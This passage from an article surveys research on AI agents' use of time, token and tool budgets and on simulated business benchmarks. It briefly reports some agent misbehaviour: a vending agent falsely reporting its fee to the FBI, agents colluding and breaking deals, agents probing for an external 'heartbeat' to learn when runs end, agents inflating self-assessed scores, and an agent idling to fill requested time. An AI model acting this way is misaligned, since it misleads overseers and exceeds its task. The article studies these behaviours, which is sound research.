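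The training differed from the usual kind in that the game kept moving, new observations entered the prompt while the model was still reasoning, and the time pressure rose gradually. The table shows the reward in Snake on the kinds of task used in training, as the researchers added these changes one at a time.

| Training | 200 tokens per game step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
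| Moving game | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

New observations helped most at the slowest of these speeds, perhaps because the model had time to use them. In both games, the fully trained model matched or beat a version trained to act without reasoning, even at 50 tokens per step. So some reasoning was still worthwhile under heavy time pressure, if the model had learned to keep it short.

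AgileThinker did much worse in this comparison, but it started from a model trained in paused games. Results from two simple games are weak evidence about a three-day job, in which the environment may stay the same for hours and then change in a minute. Still, the billing agent could benefit from seeing a message such as "stop, the bank has changed the file format" before it finishes reasoning about the old format.

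### Reusing earlier reasoning

An agent does not need to think again before every action if its earlier reasoning still applies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured how long reasoning remains useful. They took successful runs, kept the reasoning up to a certain turn, deleted all later reasoning, and had the model choose each later action again four times. Some reasoning was enough for only the next action, while some supported several more.

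Repeating this test for every turn would be expensive, so the researchers' training method, RACE, uses a cheaper measure. It calculates how likely the model is to choose the original action with and without the reasoning at a given turn. With $\ell_j$ for the average log-probability per token of action $j$, RACE removes the reasoning at turn $t$ only if

$$\ell_j^{\text{with}} - \ell_j^{\text{without}} \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j \ge t.$$

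The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the next action and all later ones, so a plan that matters five turns later is kept. The model then learns when to skip reasoning from the shortened runs, first by imitating them and later during reinforcement learning.

The table compares RACE with standard training of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens per run, standard | Reasoning tokens per run, RACE | Turns without reasoning, RACE |
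|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch (finding facts) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

The amount of reasoning fell by a third to four fifths, while success hardly changed. On ScienceWorld, reinforcement learning made the model skip reasoning on more turns but roughly doubled the length of its reasoning on the others. On DeepSearch, where almost every turn brings new information, the model rarely skipped reasoning but saved tokens by keeping it shorter.

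RACE tests whether the model would repeat its original action, not whether that action was good. If the model overlooked a later effect in its original reasoning, removing that reasoning doesn't change the action, so RACE would mark the turn as needing no thought. During reinforcement learning, RACE removes reasoning only from successful runs. This limits the problem when the harm shows up in the final result, but not when it appears after that.

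### How many actions to take before looking again

An agent can also save time by committing to several actions at once. Suppose the billing agent has to convert 200 invoice templates. Each conversion takes $w$ = 1 minute and checking the results takes $c$ = 2 minutes, however many templates there are. Each conversion has a chance $e$ = 0.01 of an error that spoils everything after it until the next check. If the agent checks after every $h$ templates, checks and wasted work cost roughly

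$$\frac{c}{h} + \frac{e\,w\,(h-1)}{2}$$

minutes per template. The cost is lowest at $h = \sqrt{2c/(ew)}$, which is 20 templates. If errors are four times as common, the best number falls to 10. The formula assumes that the agent can redo spoiled work, so it doesn't apply to sending invoices to customers.

The best number of actions to commit to at once also changes within a task. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An agent that always committed to four moves miscounted and pushed a box into a corner on the third move, which made the puzzle impossible to solve. An agent that could vary the number looked again after one risky push, then made the safe moves in longer blocks.

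PACE (unrelated to the history-shortening system of the same name) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to choose its actions and whether to carry out one, two, four or eight of them before it looks again. The model has a fixed number of decisions per attempt, such as six in Sokoban, and fails if it runs out.

The researchers compared PACE with the same trained model committing to a fixed number of actions at a time, from one to eight. They chose the best fixed number for each test after seeing the results, but PACE still had a higher success rate in all seven tests, by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points, and used fewer decisions. It solved 60.9% of sliding puzzles, compared with 45.3% for the best fixed number, and completed 48.7% of household tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 38.5%. In Sokoban, the rates were 35.9% and 32.8%. These percentages suggest the test had 64 puzzles, so the gap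 would be only two puzzles.

In both puzzles, PACE tended to commit to fewer moves at once when it was far from the solution. On one group of science tasks, it chose eight actions in 83% of its decisions, yet succeeded 20 percentage points more often than a policy that always chose eight. Looking again at a few well-chosen moments may therefore account for much of the benefit, although the researchers caution that the pattern does not show which choices caused the gain.

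Simply telling a model to choose the number itself gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles when it chose, compared with 43.8% at the best fixed number tested. On short science tasks, it did worse when it chose, scoring 46.3% compared with 58.2%. The PACE experiments measure decisions rather than minutes, so they don't show how much time an agent would save.

### Dividing one budget between several problems

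An agent that spends time on one part of a job has less for the rest, so it may have to leave a problem unfinished to reach a more valuable one. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, had one token budget for the whole exam and could answer in any order. The seven models included DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

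The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On 20-question exams, they tended to use fewer tokens on later questions, with an average correlation of −0.48 between a question's position and the tokens used. The correlation between point value and tokens was only 0.11. Five of the models, all small enough for the researchers to run themselves, made a serious attempt at 80% of the questions on the shortest exams but only 40% on the longest.

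In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the models also spent about a third of their reasoning on questions that they got wrong even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. When the easiest questions carried the most points but came last, the two DeepSeek-V4 models worked in roughly the given order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when those questions came first.

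On the longest exams, a prompt that asked for a plan raised the share of questions those five models attempted from 40% to 54%. The models spread their effort more evenly, but it was still almost unrelated to how many points each question was worth. All seven models would have scored higher on these exams, by 5.0 points on average, if they had given each question an equal share of the budget. Part of this gain may come from answering each question separately, which removes interference between questions.

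Unlike exam questions, the parts of a software project depend on each other. The study also did not include the leading commercial models. An agent that works down a list in the same way could still spend Monday on the invoice layout and have no time left to check the tax rules. To avoid this, it also has to know how much time and budget it has left.

### A separate process for deciding what to do next

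A harness can make these decisions explicit. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, work at Meta and built a system with a controller that assigns work and workers that carry it out. The controller repeats a cycle of four stages:

1. Assess: it updates a short account of what the run has established and what remains to be done.
2. Propose: it lists possible next pieces of work without seeing the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas get onto the list.
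3. Evaluate: it weighs each proposal against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. Dispatch: it writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results they should see, or stops and submits an answer.

The evaluation stage roughly estimates the value of computation, because the model writes an assessment of whether an option is worth the resources it would use instead of calculating an expected value. Each stage can take several model calls, all of which count towards the budget.

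For comparison, the researchers built a direct-control agent with the same model, workers and budget. It chooses each action in a single call, based on the full history. They tested both agents on ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each task, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, using the program's documentation. Scores are the average share of hidden tests passed with a budget of 1,200 model calls.

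| Model | mini-SWE Agent | Codex or Claude Code | Direct control | Four-stage control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | not tested | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 58.0% (Codex) | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 65.5% (Claude Code) | 65.3% | 67.2% |

The four-stage system also scored higher with all three models on three sets of reasoning problems, by about 4 points on average. Across all the tests, its gain over direct control ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 points.

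With GPT-5.5, both agents had a budget of 1,200 calls, but direct control stopped after about 18% of them (roughly 216), while four-stage control used nearly all of them. Part of the 7.8-point difference may therefore come from making more calls. The comparison of the two designs is still fair, because deciding when to stop is one of the controller's tasks. However, it does not show that four-stage control uses each call better.

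With Opus 4.8, direct control's calls rose from 376 to 768 when its budget grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. This suggests that extra calls alone are not enough. The researchers changed the controller's stages, its memory and its summary of the run all at once, so it is unclear which of these changes helped.

A controller also has to recognise good work. On a set of difficult proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers rated their confidence in their own answers higher for a correct proof than for an incorrect one only 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller rated the correct proof higher 88% of the time, but some runs still contained a correct answer that the agent did not submit.

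More deliberation sometimes made results worse. On chess problems, four-stage control did worse than direct control, and the sampled runs suggested that repeated checking had overturned correct answers. With a budget of only 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with four-stage control and 62.7% with direct control, and GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with four-stage control. For Opus, four-stage control began to outperform direct control at a budget somewhere between 400 and 1,200 calls.

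## Can agents keep to a deadline or a budget?

An agent has to know how much time has passed to divide the rest sensibly, but a language model has no internal clock. Nothing in its prompt shows how long each token took to write, so it can only infer the time from clues in the prompt such as a timestamp in a log, the date of a file or a line reporting that tests finished in 2.34 seconds.

Counting tokens is a poor substitute for a clock. At 80 tokens per second, an agent writes 2,000 tokens in 25 seconds, but on a server half as fast it needs 50. Tools also add time that leaves hardly any trace in the prompt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of a run of $N$ steps as

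$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ is the time the model takes to write step $i$ and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ is the time its tools take.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how much agents depend on such clues by asking them how long a finished run had taken. With the transcript intact, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The test covered only 23 tasks, and short science questions accounted for most of the error for the two OpenAI models.

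Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that may also have used an external "heartbeat" to try to find out when their runs would end. Those agents were apparently from internal OpenAI runs.

### Working for as long as the user asks

AgentTime, the benchmark that includes this test, measures whether agents can work for a set time, forecast how long a task will take and estimate afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include coding, computer use, exam questions and automated research.

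To test the first skill, the researchers added to each task an instruction to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes, and do as well as possible in that time. Each agent attempted every task three times in fresh sessions, and each requested time was usually four times as long as the one before. Requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time, and a separate timer recorded how long they worked. They could run past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended runs at twice the longest time requested for that task.

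The table counts a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the request.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical miss | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

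Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the requests for the shortest times and stopped early on 89% of those for the longest. The requested time made more difference on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming-contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. The 5% margin is hard to meet on these, because a request for 75 seconds allows an error of less than four seconds, and a single step can take longer than that.

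A request to work for an hour is also different from a deadline in an hour, which an agent can meet by finishing early. If the requests had been deadlines with a 5% allowance, Astra would have met 66% of them, Fable 59% and Sol 52%. The gap between Astra and Fable almost disappears. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents might behave differently if given a deadline.

To test whether the harness caused the differences, the researchers swapped harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Fable was on time in 5% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex. Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code. Part of Astra's drop may be because the swapped runs used a different provider. In both harnesses, Astra's runtime still followed the requested time far more closely than Fable's, so most of the difference came from the model.

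Fable had a clock but did not always check it early enough. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, then started counting from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. Sol ended most runs too early or too late, even though it could say afterwards almost exactly how long a run had taken.

### What agents do with the extra time

An agent can also stop on time without working the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11 runs, Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job during the last fifth of the run. It re-checked earlier work in 24 runs, and in the other 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. Re-checking may be useful, as with the billing agent's invoice comparison, so only the sleeping clearly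 wasted time.

Asking agents to work longer usually did not improve their scores. The longest requested duration for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks. It stayed the same on nearly two thirds and fell on roughly one in eight. Since each agent ran each task only once per requested duration, some of the rises and falls are probably due to chance. Some tasks also left little room for improvement. For example, the three models already answered 86% to 96% of a set of difficult science questions correctly.

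Stopping early can still lower the quality of the work. On one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. An agent that stops when it thinks it has finished needs to judge its own work well, and earlier tests by the same researchers suggest that agents often don't. When agents rebuilt programs from documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score.

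AgentTime tested only one wording of the request, always at maximum reasoning effort. Only four tasks had a requested time longer than 8.3 hours, so the results are weak evidence about a job like the billing move. Runtime also depends on how fast the provider serves the model, which may change from month to month.

### Forecasting how long a task will take

In a separate test, the researchers asked each agent how long a task would take, then ran the task in a new session without requesting a duration. Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median runtime was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

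People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take. The agents may have been repeating how long such work takes people, but this could explain only part of their overestimates, because in an earlier test they gave different estimates for people and for themselves. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled person than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

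Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but it missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.18. An agent with a clock can pace itself without knowing how much work is left. The billing agent also needs a forecast, because it has to decide on Monday whether it can finish the whole move by five on Wednesday.

### Budgets of tool calls and tokens

Tool calls are easier to track than minutes, because a harness can count them exactly. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces BATS, a system for agents with a limited number of tool calls. A component called Budget Tracker shows the agent how many calls it has left. The agent still chooses which tools to call and whether checking an answer is worth the calls it would use.

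Agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies when they had many calls left than when they had few. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find an obscure fact on the web. Without the budget information, it ran one direct search after another until it had used up its calls, and answered incorrectly. The paper reports consistent gains across models and benchmarks, and attributes them to better use of each call. However, as Ma and colleagues point out, a budget of calls doesn't account for how long each call takes. A hundred quick file searches would count the same as a hundred overnight payment runs.

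An agent that knows its remaining budget may still fail to notice that it is no longer enough to finish the task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents could warn of this. They recorded complete runs without telling the agent about any budget. Then they showed the same model each run up to a certain step and how much it had used by then. The model had to predict a range for how much more it would need, or say that it could not finish the task within the budget.

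The five models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They had to predict mainly their own token use in the first three tasks, and money, weeks and storage space in the warehouse.

Every model underestimated its remaining needs more often than it overestimated them, in all four settings. The forecasts in AgentTime tended to be too high, but they came from different models, were in minutes and were made before the work began. Together, the two results don't show whether agents are generally too optimistic.

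On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they detected the failure only in the last 20%. In the billing move, which lasts 56 hours, the last 20% begins at about six on Wednesday morning. That leaves little time to bring in help or postpone the switch.

A model's skill at a task was a poor guide to how well it predicted the task's cost. On software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most problems (72%), but its predicted ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, and its ranges contained the true figure 44% of the time. Its higher rate was partly due to wide ranges, and Opus did better on a score that penalised width.

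Even imperfect warnings can save money. Stopping a run whenever the model labeled it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 40 of 100 jobs fail and each failed job costs $10 in tokens. Early stopping then saves $112 to $256 but loses about two to four jobs that would have succeeded. If each finished job is worth $1,000, the agent should keep going, because the lost jobs are worth more than the savings.

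Training improved the warnings more than the cost estimates. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning failed completely.

### When a check is worth its cost

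Staying within a budget also depends on which checks an agent pays for. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave agents the numbers they need to decide whether to gather more information. In one task, the agent could answer a factual question at once or search for information first. A search multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor, $\gamma$. The agent should search if

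$$\gamma\, p_{\text{search}} \ge p_{\text{direct}},$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of a correct answer with and without the search. If a search makes the agent right 90% of the time and reduces the reward by a fifth, searching is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agent should therefore search unless it has more than a 72% chance of being right already.

This rule fails if the agent misjudges its own knowledge. Suppose it believes it has a 95% chance of being right, but the true chance is 40%. It answers at once and earns 0.4 on average, although searching would have earned 0.72. The researchers therefore asked the model for its confidence, corrected that number using past results and put it in the prompt. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

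In another task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could accept a penalty to test one feature of the format, such as the character that separates columns, or run its code and risk a larger penalty if the code failed. A small separate model estimated the likely format from the file's name. Agents given these estimates adapted their checks to the situation better than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their performance declined gradually as the estimates got worse.

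Ding and colleagues conclude that models can often weigh the benefit of a check against the resources it uses once they have the right probabilities. This is encouraging for harness design, but someone has to supply those probabilities, and a company that moves its billing system once has few past results to estimate them from.

### Showing an agent how much time is left

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested the effect of a countdown. Two copies of a model negotiated a job contract, with time limits of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The agents chose what to say and offer, and could accept an offer or walk away. Each message used as much time as it would take to speak at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this rule.

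GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when it was given only the total time, and in 32% when each message also included the number of seconds left. The quality of the offers hardly changed, but the agents were much more likely to accept them.

The model negotiated well when the limit was a number of turns, reaching a deal 98% to 100% of the time with five to nine turns. In the version without a countdown, its messages averaged about 93 words and took about 37 seconds each, so a 240-second limit left room for about six. The agents had enough information to estimate this but apparently did not act on it.

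Telling the same model at every turn to act with urgency, without giving any number, led to more deals than the countdown did. The researchers also told agents to work out the remaining time themselves before each message. The table shows how often each model reached a deal in that test.

| Information or instruction | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
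| Instruction to track the time | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Seconds left at each turn | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

The countdown helped significantly in only five of ten model configurations, and some of the others rarely reached a deal under any condition. In a second negotiation scenario, the gains were only three to five percentage points. The models are also older than those in AgentTime. The best way to present time differed between models, so the results support testing a harness's method on the model it will run.

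An agent may also need to learn of events before it finishes its current task. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes actions and observations as separate streams of events, so observations can arrive while an action is still under way. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a long work document while emails with deadlines arrived. It could check and answer emails, set reminders or continue writing. Simulated time advanced as it generated text.

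When the agent saw new emails only after finishing a section or document, it missed 53% of the deadlines in those emails. Checking at regular intervals reduced this to 44%, and seeing each email as it arrived reduced it to 31%. The interruptions barely affected the document. In a cooking simulation with one dish, regular checks worked almost as well as immediate alerts. But with several dishes, the agent completed 72% of the time-critical dishes with regular checks and 94% with immediate alerts.

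### Training agents to respect a limit

If thinking time has no consequences in training, a model has no incentive to limit it. Li and colleagues showed this in a small simulation in which an agent chose among five levels of thought, with slower levels more accurate. They trained one agent as if thinking took no time and another with thinking time counted. When both faced deadlines, the first agent chose the slowest level 94% of the time and missed 79% of its deadlines. The second chose the slowest level 21% of the time, missed no deadlines and succeeded almost three times as often.

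The same idea worked for a language model with a limit on tokens. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems, each with a stated budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The model controlled how much it wrote and earned a reward only if its answer was correct and within the budget. With a 1,000-token budget, it met both conditions 73% of the time. A version trained only for correct answers met both 28% of the time, although it was slightly more accurate when the budget was ignored (79% compared with 77%).

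Ma and colleagues trained the same base model to keep to limits in seconds. It knew its time limit and could call a timer, and it controlled how long it reasoned and which tools it used. It first imitated examples that finished on time, then learned from the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late} \\ r_f & \text{if on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi t}{2T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if on time and correct.}\end{cases}$$

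Here $r_f$ is a small fixed reward, $r$ is the reward for a correct answer, $t$ is the time used and $T_{\max}$ is the limit. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, is a bonus for using more of the available time.

For the main test, the researchers gave each model three quarters of the time it had needed without a limit. The table shows the share of answers that Qwen3-8B completed on time after different kinds of training.

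| Training | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation of on-time examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then the time-aware reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, and on MATH the reward added nothing. Accuracy also rose, but many on-time answers to the harder questions were still wrong. The trained model checked the timer on every question, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 8% of the science questions. The trained model also improved greatly at four text adventure games, but it had trained on all four, so those gains may not carry over to new games.

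Both training experiments used short problems, so they don't show whether the habit would last through a job of several days. The bonus for using more time could also teach a model to delay an answer it already has, much as Astra slept after finishing, because a correct answer at half the limit earns only 71% of the bonus. The reward used by Li and colleagues has no such bonus, and their model used an average of 1,409 tokens when it could have used 8,000.

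## Do agents invest for later when they run a business?

Running a business tests whether an agent will give something up now for a larger gain later. Money spent on stock comes back only when customers buy it, and an order that ships late today can cost sales next month by damaging the shop's reputation. Because cash, stock, prices and reputation carry each decision forward, the final balance adds up the effects of them all:

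$$B_T = B_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{income}_t - \text{costs}_t).$$

Here $B_0$ is the money at the start and $B_T$ is the money after $T$ days. The gain, $B_T - B_0$, is an undiscounted return. To maximise it, an agent should make every investment that pays for itself before the end, unless the spending would leave it unable to pay its bills in the meantime.

### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

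Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 2,218 dollars in cash and inventory over five runs, but its worst run ended at 476 dollars. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and finished with 844 dollars.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent read the expected delivery date in an email and assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived. They had not, so its attempt to restock failed. The goods could still have arrived later that day, but instead of checking again in the afternoon, the agent decided that the business was collapsing and sent out notices of closure. When the daily fee continued, it reported the fee to the FBI as a crime. The agent chose badly because it was wrong about its current situation, not because it was short-sighted, so looking further ahead would not have helped.

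A full memory does not explain these breakdowns well either. Across the models, Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.17) between the day the agent's memory filled up and the day the agent stopped selling.

The successor runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, ahead of the other two competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

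### Larger simulated businesses

Four tests from 2026 give agents more to decide. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a start-up with eight employees, where it chooses which jobs to accept and who works on them. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent sets prices, advertising, research and customer support for a company that sells software subscriptions. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run up to four online shops and bargain with 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to vending, with 20 machines that share one warehouse.

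| Test | Simulated time | Starting money | Best model | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 200,000 dollars | 1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6) | 14,000 (Grok 4.20) |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 1 million dollars | 12.6 million (Claude Fable 5) | Bankrupt in every run (four models) |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 100,000 yuan | 1.43 million (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1,100 (Qwen3.5-Plus) |
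| AutoVend | 180 days | 40,000 yuan | 309,000 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 92,000 (Kimi K3) |

The figures for CEO-Bench are each model's best of three runs, and the others are averages over three or five runs.

Simple rule-based programs beat most of the models. In AutoVend, one program set stock targets from the last 30 days of sales and restocked weekly. It finished with 211,000 yuan, ahead of four of the five models, using only information the agents could also see. In CEO-Bench, a program that kept prices fixed and concentrated its advertising on a few customer groups earned 15.8 million dollars, more than any model. That comparison is less fair because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the program and reported the best result.

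### Where agents failed to invest

In YC-Bench, the agent invests mainly by building clients' trust. Each job it completes for a client raises that client's trust, which gives the agent access to better jobs and cuts the work they need by up to half. Each completed job also slightly lowers every other client's trust.

Suppose a job takes ten days and the agent has 250 working days. Without trust, it completes 25 jobs. If five jobs for one client built enough trust to halve the work on later ones, an agent that stayed with this client would need 50 days for the first five and could complete another 40 in the remaining 200, for a total of 45. But it would see no benefit from staying until after day 50. In the actual test, trust builds gradually, and the strongest models pulled ahead after about 60 days.

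Those models concentrated early on one or two clients. Most others stayed near the bottom of the trust scale with most clients, and He and colleagues found that the agent's notes listed preferred clients in only 6 of 30 runs. The instructions explained how trust worked, and the agent could look up its standing with each client at any time, so ignorance or forgetting doesn't explain the result well. This is the clearest case of missed investment in these tests. But He and colleagues describe the choice of clients as indiscriminate, which could mean the agent had no plan as easily as it could mean it preferred early money.

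Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept too little stock in AutoVend. Its shelves were about a third full on average, and its machines were empty on 25% of machine-days. It wasted almost nothing and earned the highest gross profit per yuan of stock, but it finished with 103,000 yuan, less than half of what the simple program earned.

AutoVend counts unexpired stock at cost, so buying more would not have lowered the agent's score that day. Fuller machines also attract more customers in the simulation. But the agent already had some of the missing products in the warehouse, so its failure was not entirely a failure to invest. It may have been saving money on restocking visits, which cost 35 yuan each, or it may have lost track of which machines were empty.

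In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its best run ended with $71,000 of the original $1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 tried a wider range of strategies early on and reached $2.4 million in its best run. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy in the last weeks. It spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors copy more slowly than general improvements. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, spent 11% of its development money on them.

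These comparisons do not show that caution caused the poor results. A company that has already lost most of its money may have to cut spending, even if its manager plans far ahead.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, but no model they tested finished above its starting balance. The agents should have done better if their main problem was neglect of the distant future, which matters less in a short run. Investments also have less time to pay off, but an agent that took this into account could have spent less. The poor scores in the full simulation therefore probably reflect more than short-sightedness.

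The evidence on reputation is also mixed. In E-Commerce Bench, a shop with the worst reputation gets only 15% of the demand it would have with the best, before limits on market size. High prices lead customers to return more goods, so the shop pays more in refunds and its reputation suffers. GPT-5.6 Sol's pricing added 4.5 percentage points to its return rate. It had the largest refunds of any model, at 1.62 million yuan, but still earned the most. Qwen3.5-Plus's pricing added 5.9 points, and it finished last. Whether accepting more returns is profitable therefore depends on how much the higher prices bring in.

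### Spending too much, forgetting and miscounting

Some agents failed by investing too fast. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent has to wait nine days after shipping before it can withdraw the money from a sale. In one example, an order of 40 items cost 2,447 yuan on the first day and brought in its first cash on day 16. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended in bankruptcy on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. An agent goes bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, so both agents must have been overdrawn by day 8.

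The same model came third overall, with an average of 702,000 yuan. If its two bankrupt runs ended with almost no money, the other three averaged about 1.2 million. There was a similar trade-off in how much cash the models kept in reserve. The two highest earners kept the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, while the three that always kept more than 15,000 yuan finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Fan and colleagues conclude that a large reserve helps an agent survive but limits its growth.

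Other agents ran short of cash while they had money in their sales platform accounts. Across all runs, the bank balance was negative on 177 mornings, and on 66 of these the agent could have covered the shortfall with a single withdrawal from the platform. These agents overlooked something they could do immediately, which is different from undervaluing the future.

Agents also misjudged how much work they could handle. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job could meet its deadline, along with a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without checking any of them, and over the run it averaged about seven at once. Employees split their time between jobs, so two five-day jobs done together both finish on day ten. Done in turn, they finish on days five and ten, so working on both at once gains nothing and may miss a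 deadline. Too few staff per job caused 41% of this agent's failures.

The test's instructions may be partly responsible, because they told agents to run several jobs at once when possible. Gemini 3 Flash followed a simpler, fixed routine with little foresight. It accepted a job, assigned all eight employees and moved on, with hardly any notes. It averaged 394,000 dollars and never went bankrupt. Sonnet, which had sound rules but didn't follow them, averaged 103,000 dollars and went bankrupt in two of three runs.

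Agents in AutoVend made similar costing errors. One using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid another 35 yuan to visit a machine and add four items, though the machine had earned only 5 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit. Another, using Kimi K3, ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including products that had not sold at all in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one of these unsold products when the warehouse already held 2,158. So an agent can spend heavily on the future without a sensible forecast of the return.

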